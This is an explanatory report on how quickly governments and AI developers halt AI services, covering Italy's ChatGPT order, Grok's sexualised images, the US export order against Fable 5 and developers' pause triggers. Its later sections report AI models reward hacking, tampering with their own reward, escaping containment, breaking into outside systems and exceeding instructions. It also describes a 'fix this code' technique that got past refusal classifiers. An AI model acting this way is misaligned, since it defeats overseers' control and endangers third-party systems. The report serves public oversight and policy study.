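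Two weeks later, on 16 July, the civil-rights organisation NAACP (2025) and the local group Young, Gifted & Green appealed to the county's air pollution board. They challenged both the permit and the department's decisions on the temporary turbines. xAI and the department asked the board to dismiss the appeal, and on 15 December the board voted six to one to end the case.

The appeal took five months, which is not especially slow, but it ended about 18 months after the data centre opened. The department had not issued the permit until 13 months after the opening. xAI had already released Grok 3, which it trained at the site, in February 2025. A win for the neighbours could have reduced later pollution, but it could not have undone their earlier exposure or affected the finished model.

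A German-style rule might not have helped much either. In Germany a neighbour's challenge to a permit normally suspends it, although the law makes exceptions, notably for building permits. If the Memphis appeal had suspended the permit, xAI might have relied on its temporary turbines for as long as the exemption allowed and delayed the cleaner permanent ones. The neighbours needed a rule that kept every turbine off until the company had a permit and the time for an appeal had passed. Such a rule would have delayed the data centre even if the permit was sound, and that delay would have hurt a company racing its competitors.

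The dispute has since moved across the state line to Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI plans to run 41 turbines for a second data centre. The state issued a permit on 10 March 2026, according to the NAACP (2026), and the same groups and a local coalition appealed on 9 April. If *Primary documents*, an anonymous timeline of the dispute, is right, 27 turbines were already running there without permits in December 2025, so suspending the new permit would not by itself switch them off.

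## Can a government suspend an AI service before its investigation ends?

A government can often suspend an AI service itself and investigate afterwards, whereas the neighbours of xAI's data centre had to persuade an appeals board before anything could stop. Since 2023, officials have suspended a chatbot that leaked data, another that altered photographs to make people appear undressed, and Anthropic's most capable models. None of these officials used a law written for AI, although several countries now have one.

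### Stop powers in AI laws

Perez searched forty AI governance instruments, including statutes, technical standards and company policies, for provisions on halting AI systems. Seven contain a binding one: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Korean acts, two Chinese sets of rules and Vietnam's AI law. A provision counts if it lets an authority order a halt, requires a company to carry one out, or requires developers to build in the ability to halt. The other thirty-three either don't mention halting or only recommend it.

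Some of the seven have very limited effects. California's act, for example, requires a company that licenses out an AI generator to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the generator's ability to label its output as AI-made, but the generator keeps running for everyone else. Only the EU act, the Vietnamese law and the older Korean act provide for stopping a system in operation. The EU act gives the stop button to the company using the system and its staff, and no public authority can use it.

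The Asian laws differ mainly in what has to happen before an official can act.

| Law | Who can order a stop | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, AI law (in force March 2026) | The competent state agency | A serious incident |
| Korea, informatisation act (provision from 2020) | The head of any central agency | Imminent harm to life or body |
| Korea, AI act (in force January 2026) | The science minister | An investigation that finds a breach |
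| China, generative AI rules (2023) | The relevant regulators | The company refuses to correct a problem, or the case is serious |
| China, rules on human-like chatbots (in force July 2026) | The relevant regulators | The company refuses to correct a problem |

Korea's older act comes closest to an emergency brake, because an agency can use it before anyone is harmed. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. Perez doubts that the act would work in an emergency, because the power is spread across the central government and no office is responsible for using it. Vietnam's agencies normally have to wait for an incident. The exception is systems that were already running when the law took effect, which have 12 to 18 months to comply. The state can ask for these to be suspended as soon as it decides that they risk causing serious harm.

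No American AI law gives an agency a comparable power, though the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would create one. The survey also covers only instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI. It therefore excludes data protection, competition and export law, where governments have found their quickest powers so far.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 79 of the AI Act assigns dangerous systems to market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products on sale. An authority that suspects that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights first evaluates whether the system complies with the Act. If the system does not comply, the authority gives the company at most 15 working days to fix, withdraw or recall it. The authority bans or restricts the system only if the company fails to do enough. Under Article 82, the authority can also demand changes to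 a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous.

Such a ban is provisional because other member states and the European Commission can object to it later. It still comes after the national evaluation, for which the Act sets no time limit. If the evaluation took 60 days and the company used its full 15 working days, the ban would come on about day 81.

The authority also has to identify a duty that the company has broken, and the EU has postponed many of these duties. Article 79 has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force a few days earlier and delayed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. Until then, authorities can act mainly against practices that the Act bans outright and against breaches of its transparency rules.

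Article 93 separately lets the Commission require providers to restrict, withdraw or recall general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build on. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power also became enforceable in August 2026. No authority appears to have used either article by early December, which isn't surprising after four months.

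### Italy's order against ChatGPT

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a national authority temporarily ban a company from processing personal data. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used this power against OpenAI after a bug in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023 showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days after the leak, the Garante's president, acting alone, signed an urgent order for OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked Italian users the next day, four months after ChatGPT's launch.

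Besides objecting to the leak, the Garante thought that OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models on personal data, had not told people that it was doing so, and did nothing to keep young children away. On 11 April the authority published a list of what OpenAI had to do by the end of the month. OpenAI put up a fuller privacy notice, let people object to the use of their data for training, and asked users to confirm their age. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, after 28 days.

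OpenAI did not have to retrain or delete the model, so the model kept whatever it had learned from Italians' data. The halt changed how the company treated users from then on. To usefully address a complaint about training, regulators would have had to intervene before ChatGPT was public.

The investigation ran for another 18 months. In November 2024 the Garante found that OpenAI had broken the law and fined it €15 million. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome reportedly annulled the fine in March 2026. The ruling concerned the fine and did not settle whether the halt was justified. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days after the halt began and then recovered. Use of tools for getting round internet blocks rose, which may partly explain the recovery.

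Italy would find it harder to repeat its 2023 suspension of ChatGPT. At the time, OpenAI had no EU office responsible for its data processing, so each national data protection authority could act alone. OpenAI has had one in Ireland since February 2024, so the Irish authority now takes the lead. Another authority can still impose an urgent measure in its own country, but for no more than three months.

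### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's social network X gave users a button for editing posted pictures with Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. Many used it to digitally undress women and children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in the eleven days from 29 December, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

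European regulators responded within days, but with investigations. Ofcom, which enforces Britain's online safety law, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal case a week later. The European Commission ordered X on 8 January to preserve its internal documents and opened its own case on 26 January. The Commission can impose interim measures under the EU's rules for large platforms, but imposed none that month.

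Indonesia was the first country to block Grok, on 10 January, 12 days after the period covered by the estimate began. Malaysia followed a day later. X had meanwhile allowed only paying subscribers to generate images through Grok's replies, and on 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X promised improvements.

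The blocks covered two countries and came after most of the images in that estimate had been made. X's own restriction was potentially far more useful because it could reach every user at once, but when Reuters reporters tested Grok later in January, it still sexualised photographs in most of their attempts, including when they told it that the person had not consented. A restriction that filters only some requests is also hard to verify from outside, whereas anyone can see whether a whole service is down.

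A similar episode might now fall under the AI Act's ban on "nudification" apps, which the European Commission says has applied since 2 December 2026. Because the ban makes the practice illegal, the evaluation should be shorter. But if an authority then gave the company the full 15 working days to comply, that would be three weeks, about twice as long as Grok took to make its three million images.

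### Meta's exclusion of rival chatbots from WhatsApp

In the WhatsApp case, regulators wanted to keep rival AI services running by suspending Meta's exclusion of them. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, changed its business terms on 15 October 2025 to exclude other companies' general-purpose AI assistants, leaving only its own Meta AI. Assistants already on WhatsApp had until 15 January 2026, and OpenAI and Microsoft announced that theirs would leave.

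Italy's competition authority was already investigating Meta's use of WhatsApp to promote Meta AI. On 22 December, it ordered Meta to suspend its new exclusionary terms in Italy, 68 days after they appeared and more than three weeks before the January deadline. Kirkwood (2026), in *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU's Competition Law*, recounts that the Commission opened its investigation for the rest of the EU on 4 December and told Meta in February that it intended to impose interim measures. It did not impose them until 9 June, 237 days after the terms appeared and 145 days after the January deadline.

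The legal test partly explains the difference from the data protection case. The Commission can act provisionally to prevent serious and irreparable harm to competition, but it must also show that the conduct looks unlawful at first sight, according to Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*. It must put its objections to the company and hear the reply. Halfway through this process, in March, Meta let rivals back in for a fee, and the Commission had to issue a second set of objections on 15 April to explain why the fee was in practice equivalent to the ban. The hearing followed on 5 May, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*. A company under investigation can apparently gain several months by replacing a practice with a milder version of it.

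Commissioner Teresa Ribera said when announcing the order that competition "can be lost long before a final decision is adopted", according to the European Commission. Digital Watch's *EU orders Meta to restore access for AI assistants* reports that Meta had five working days to restore access on the old terms. The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first.

Meta's main objection is that some of the world's largest companies now get for free a product that ordinary European businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). If Meta is right, the interim order could wrongly cost it up to three years of fees. Ribera answered that the fee was too high for competitors to survive. In its full decision, published in October, the Commission also rejected Meta's claims that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical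 strain justified keeping them out (MLex, *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*).

Meta challenged the order in court in August (Ferrari and Hirst, 2026, *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp*). The order stays in force during the appeal unless the court suspends it. The Commission had used its power to issue interim orders only once before under current competition law, according to Meta's lawyers at Slaughter and May. In 2001 an EU court suspended an earlier interim order against the data company IMS Health, and that defeat may have made officials cautious.

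The table compares these cases with the American order against Fable 5. It gives the number of days from the first harm or warning to the first stop. For the two WhatsApp cases, it gives the number of days to the order in each case instead.

| | First harm or warning | Stop or order | Days | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | Data leak, 20 March 2023 | 31 March 2023 | 11 | Data protection |
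| Grok, Indonesia | Wave of images from 29 December 2025 | 10 January 2026 | 12 | Online content |
| WhatsApp, Italy | New terms, 15 October 2025 | 22 December 2025 | 68 | Competition |
| WhatsApp, EU | New terms, 15 October 2025 | 9 June 2026 | 237 | Competition |
| Fable 5, United States | Amazon's report, 11 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | 1 | Export control |

The three fastest suspensions came from officials who could act without a formal hearing. Both competition authorities gave Meta a chance to reply before they acted, a step that took the Commission months.

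### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the less restricted version, only to a small group of partners who use it to defend software and infrastructure. It released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect risky requests and divert them to a weaker model. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had told the government the release date several times and that the government had not objected.

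Accounts of the next three days conflict. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June, cited a national security threat without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. According to Digital Today's summary of Politico's report, senior officials, including the Treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff, held an emergency meeting on Thursday and spent Friday asking Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily.

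When that failed, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the letter that reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required a separate licence before the company exported either model anywhere or made it available to any "foreign person", including its own foreign employees in the United States. It gave no end date. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report of a call that evening. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly said that the company could not keep the model available on these terms, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." If that account is accurate, the government used the limit on foreigners as a legal means of forcing a complete withdrawal.

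The decision involved few people. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

### The legal basis

On 16 June, Bloomberg published the letter, which the government had not released. Lawyers could then see that it was an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department has often used such letters to stop sales of chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, written before the leak, found nothing new in this type of letter but called the breadth of this order unprecedented.

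The letter cited two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for fearing this. However, the law firm found no precedent for using the provision against all foreigners, whatever their country or purpose.

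A more basic objection is that using a hosted model may not be an export. A person who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer but not the model's weights or code. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would extend export controls to remote access, which would be unnecessary if existing controls already covered it.

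The government's best reply is probably that access can leak the technology. A rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the argument weak, because the department's own rules say that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The same rules exclude compiled software, even though an engineer could also work back from it to the source code with enough effort.

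Anthropic complied and negotiated. A customer with employees in Canada, Legion LegalTech, challenged the order in court on 23 June, but the case was still pending when the department lifted the controls a week later. No court ruled on the order while it was in force, even though its legality was doubtful. This could easily happen again, because a company with a pending licence application and other government business has good reasons not to sue.

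### The disputed evidence

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who described the experiment publicly. The researchers took open-source code with known flaws, added new code with planted flaws, and asked Fable 5 to review it for security problems. The model refused. When they asked it to fix the code instead, it did. They then turned its repairs into scripts for testing the patches, working by hand in several steps.

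Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports tests that supported the company's claim that other models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. The company argues that it had deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that Amazon's technique only got requests within that margin past them.

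These results come from a company that wanted its product back in service, and Moussouris saw the report because Anthropic gave it to her. But the government released no evidence contradicting the results. An official told Axios that other models did not count as threats because none exceeded the bar Mythos had set. That argument concerns what the model could do without its safeguards. On this view, even a harmless demonstration of the trick is alarming, because the next person to use it might extract something worse.

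An experiment could have tested that fear. Thezvi suggests taking real, unpatched code with a flaw that only Mythos can find and exploit, and checking whether the "fix this code" request gets Fable 5 to find and exploit it too. If it does, the safeguard has failed in the case that matters. Anthropic and its partners had access to Mythos and suitable code, which is what the test needs. Nobody is known to have run it before the order.

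The case for including Mythos 5 was even weaker. Its users were vetted, and Anthropic had already removed some of the safeguards for them, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave them nothing new. Press reports at the time also mentioned a worry about Chinese access (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). According to thezvi, The Verge later traced that worry to a separate, brief incident some weeks earlier. On the public evidence, the order against Mythos 5 looks like a wrongful stop, and the one against Fable 5 at least premature.

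Officials' strongest complaint was about Anthropic's behaviour. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had taken the report seriously and fixed the problem or paused access. This complaint has some merit, because a voluntary pause of a few days would have harmed Anthropic much less than what followed. Even thezvi, who considers the government's reasons nonsense, thinks the company should have taken Fable 5 down while it argued. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that if every narrow bypass led to a recall, developers could hardly release anything. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided that a statute sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

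### Executive Order 14,409

Officials also accused Anthropic of failing to "honor" an executive order that President Trump had signed a week before the release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough at hacking to qualify. The section on the framework cannot be read as authorizing a mandatory licence or approval before release.

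On 9 June the framework and the tests did not exist yet. The agencies had until 1 August to write them, so a developer that waited for the framework and then allowed the full 30 days would have released its model at the end of August, about 12 weeks later than Anthropic did. Even without the framework, Anthropic had spent weeks testing the safeguards with American and British government experts. It seems to have complied with the order, though it may have failed to meet an unwritten expectation that it would do what officials asked.

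The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to gaps in the voluntary framework: a major developer could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, or 30 days could be too short to find a serious risk. The Fable episode exposed another gap. The administration imposed a licence requirement under a different law ten days after ruling out mandatory licences under this framework, and companies now have to guess which approach applies to them.

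### How the models came back

Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that in his letter Lutnick referred to "significant progress" and found that appropriate safeguards against diversion were in place. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the approved list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The department lifted all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

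Anthropic says its new classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also interrupts harmless programming work more often, so the episode still inconveniences users. According to Anthropic, government testers examined the old and new safeguards and judged both extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic also made promises that had little to do with the bypass. It promised to give government evaluators earlier access to its most advanced models, tell them quickly about serious bypasses, share its intelligence on misuse with them before publishing it, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale for rating bypasses. It will rate a bypass by how much it adds to what people can already do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easy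 it is to find. Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first criterion. If the scale had existed in June, officials and the company would at least have had shared criteria for their dispute.

Italy handled this better in 2023. The Garante published its conditions 12 days after its order, and OpenAI could work through them. Lutnick's first letter named no conditions, so Anthropic had to find out in private what would satisfy him. An official who can keep a company's best product offline without stating terms can ask for almost anything in return. Some of Anthropic's promises may well be good policy, and the company says they build on earlier cooperation, but it negotiated them while losing customers every day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reflects that imbalance in its title.

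The suspension harmed others too. Security teams lost a tool they were using to find flaws before attackers did. The British prime minister asked for an exemption and did not get one, according to reports that thezvi quotes. The order also risked shutting out the UK AI Security Institute, one of the bodies that had tested Fable 5's safeguards. A security expert told The Verge that companies were signing backup contracts with foreign suppliers and preparing to use open-weight models. If many did, the suspension pushed customers towards models that American officials cannot switch off, even though it was meant to keep a capability under American control.

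### Why the stop took only hours

Anthropic was able to comply in under five hours because Fable 5 was a hosted model, so the company and its cloud partners only had to refuse customers' requests. Anthropic's older models stayed available, and many customers could switch to one.

Because the models were hosted, the stop also affected many businesses. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that businesses had connected the models to sales platforms, programming tools and automated agents, and that some of these connections switch to the newest model automatically. A firm could therefore lose a service on Friday night without knowing it had depended on Fable 5.

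Anthropic could not obey the order as written, because it could not tell a user's nationality from a request. A provider can estimate where a request comes from, which is how OpenAI blocked users in Italy while serving everyone else. An order that excluded particular countries or accounts would have been feasible within hours and far less disruptive. Anthropic was already blocking users in adversary countries.

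Kimi K2.7, one of the models that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests, was made by Moonshot, a Chinese company that usually publishes its models' weights. The US government could not have withdrawn that model by sending a letter.

### OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6

Two weeks later, the same government treated OpenAI differently. OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to officials before launch, and on 26 June, at their request, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with them. OpenAI complied under protest, according to Perez, and called the arrangement a short-term step. It released the model generally on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release.

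Formally, the delay was voluntary and rested on cooperation agreements between the developers and the government's testing centre. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its best model overnight, so it had little reason to test what would happen if it refused. One person familiar with the Fable order had told Axios that the order amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime", and the delay to GPT-5.6 fits that description fairly well.

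The delay was a better way to allow time for review than the suspension. No customer lost a service it already depended on, and if officials had found a serious flaw, only a few known partners would have had the model. The delay was also five days shorter than the controls on Fable 5. But the public never learned what officials were testing for or what result would have kept GPT-5.6 off the market, and OpenAI would have had no body to appeal to if the delay had lasted a year instead of two weeks.

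## Do AI companies' own pause triggers work in time?

OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to. AI developers have also promised to stop on their own initiative, in policies called frontier safety frameworks, which link what a model can do to the safeguards it needs. A developer sees its test results long before any court or regulator does, so its own pause could be the quickest remedy. Between February and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI interrupted or restricted some of their own work for safety reasons at least six times. A threshold published in advance caused only one of these actions, and the rest happened because managers decided that something had gone wrong.

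### From evaluation to pause

Under a framework, the developer evaluates a model, for example by testing its knowledge of biology or having it attack practice computers. If the results reach a set threshold, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, the developer must add safeguards against misuse or against theft of the weights. If those safeguards are not ready, the developer must delay the release, stop training, or both.

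Each step leading to a pause takes time. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit in its own policy, according to its published version history (Anthropic, 2026). It then extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed tests that might underestimate a model. The trade-off is reasonable, but if a model gains a dangerous ability a month after one round, the company may not find out for another five months.

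### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety procedures could not keep up. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. It left the levels above the third largely undefined, because the company did not yet know what such models would need.

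Later versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the company more flexibility. Version 2.0, in October 2024, allowed temporary substitutes for a missing safeguard. Version 2.2, on 14 May 2025, narrowed the third level's security standard so that it no longer required protecting model weights against sophisticated insiders. Later that month, Anthropic applied that level's safeguards to a model for the first time. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been, but it shows that a developer that writes its own requirements can relax them just before they apply.

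Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in effect from 24 February 2026, dropped the general commitment to pause. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Many of the company's own plans are now goals, which Anthropic (2026) calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and promises to grade openly. According to TIME magazine, the policy still commits Anthropic to delay development if its own leaders judge both that the company leads the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The commitment would therefore not apply if they believed a rival had drawn level, however dangerous the model was.

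In April, version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic remains free to pause "in any circumstances" where it deems a pause appropriate, a freedom any company already has. Anthropic's summaries of the later updates, up to version 3.3 in May, mention no change to the conditions for delay.

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was that its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high either. It supported a laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were unclear, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

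The company also doubted that it could meet the higher levels alone. According to a RAND report it cited, protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act too, but American policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth. The new policy also warns that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes this warning.

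Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told TIME that the change was understandable but worrying. He feared that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually, with no single moment that would cause alarm.

The ambiguity argument is also weaker than it looks, because a policy can treat doubt as a trigger. Anthropic did this when it adopted the third level's safeguards without being sure that its model needed them. The argument about rivals is stronger, but it mainly counts against promising to stop alone for a long time. It doesn't rule out committing in advance to pauses of a few weeks, which Anthropic and OpenAI both later took anyway.

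### The terms at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, now has two levels for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level while it worked out further safeguards.

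The April 2025 version also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards. OpenAI must first announce the change and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets critical capability levels for its models. In the first version, from May 2024, the company said that if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development or adopt other protocols, so it did not have to pause. Under the September 2025 version, an internal body must approve a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before a model at one of these levels goes on general release. The framework also covers large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Its conditions are firmer for release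 than for training.

In December 2025, SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Almost none of the companies specified the capability at which they would pause development, which SaferAI counted among the most serious gaps. A company that copied the best practice from every existing framework would have scored only 52 per cent. The scores cover only the content of the documents, so they don't show how a company behaves under pressure. They also predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework.

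California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new text and the reasons for the change within 30 days. The state can therefore enforce a promise to pause only while that promise remains in the framework.

### Three interruptions at Anthropic

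Anthropic disclosed all three of its interruptions in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August 2026. They concerned reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns a reward for success. A model can learn to collect the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

In February, staff saw signs of this while training Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5. The model was addressing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that mentioned none, and adding disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Staff discarded three days of training, returned to a copy saved before the behaviour appeared, and changed the tasks before continuing. The problem can hardly have been more than a few days old, so correcting it required little retraining. Anthropic had not noticed a similar tendency in Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model, until late in its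 training.

By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments (tasks with their software and scoring) faster than it could check them. It also found that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which may teach a model to hide what it is doing. In April it froze all changes to the environments for about a month, though training may have continued. Staff flagged more than a tenth of the environments in use, and each flagged environment had to be fixed and recertified before it could be used in another run. Anthropic's account does not say when the first warning signs appeared.

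A later experiment suggests that the month was worthwhile. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model attacked systems outside its task and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly in the same cybersecurity simulations. The experiment used only flawed environments, so it can't show how much damage they would have done as a tenth of the normal training mix. Anthropic also admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training for longer.

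Anthropic's summer pause followed real incidents. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company, Anthropic investigated its own tests in July and found three cases in which Claude models had gained access to real outside systems. It reported them on 30 July, and the UK AI Security Institute reported another on 4 August. Anthropic stopped cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and paused the riskier training environments for several weeks, while other training continued.

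Testing resumed once the company had a program that blocks a suspected escape before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Most training restarted with a similar program, but some environments stayed off until someone reviewed them by hand.

On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic had probably already paused training of its own by then, but nobody outside the company could have known that for another 12 days.

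### OpenAI's first pause and the two months before it

OpenAI took from May to July to recognise the break-in at Hugging Face, and Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) described OpenAI's officials as "caught unaware". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) partly explains the delay. The company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor all the other runs in which a model could use tools.

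Once OpenAI understood the incident, it immediately stopped advanced models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then let individual projects resume under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued after that, but the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

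Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had mentioned a training pause by late July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The full account came on 18 August, but TechSpot noted that the company still did not give the date the slowdown began.

OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face, and also cited the Critical threshold in its framework. But managers probably started the two-week pause in reaction to an incident. Altman had already described a pause in July, and OpenAI did not conclude that any model might be Critical until the night of 6 August.

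### The threshold that worked

Based on a few days of internal tests and on experts' assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model that had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet new security controls.

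This is the clearest case of a published threshold working as intended. The stop came within days of the evidence, before any known harm from the model, and the public heard about it almost immediately. OpenAI also acted while it was still unsure whether Astra had crossed the threshold.

However, the stop was narrower than the pause in development that OpenAI had promised in its framework. Training and tests of Astra could continue wherever they met the new controls. OpenAI had not specified in advance what safeguards a Critical model would need, so it wrote the restart condition after the trigger had gone off and then judged its own compliance. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The company had restarted the large run four days earlier.

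OpenAI published evidence for that judgement. In a test of requests for forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol tried to in 56 per cent of cases and Astra in none. These are large improvements, but the results come from the company that wanted to release the model.

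### The pause in September

In August OpenAI also set a rule for individual alarms. Its monitoring system is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the safety, security and research teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI's own description still relies on people to stop the work, although Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, called the pause automatic. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

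An incident on 20 September tested the new arrangements. An agent in training got past its network restrictions and reached an outside service. An alert came within 15 minutes, and a human review team was notified three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. The same stage had taken about two months in the earlier incident. But an automatic shut-off failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

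OpenAI paused training of its latest models on 25 September, five days after the escape. It also paused evaluations and any use of those models with tools, but kept ChatGPT and its other public services running. OpenAI said it would abandon the affected training run and start a new one.

OpenAI announced the pause on the day it made the decision, hours after it disclosed a review of other incidents from the summer in which its agents exceeded their instructions on federal websites, as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which gives outsiders nothing to check.

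| Stop in 2026 | First sign to stop | Public learned | What caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, rollback in February | Probably a few days | About 6 months later | Managers' decision |
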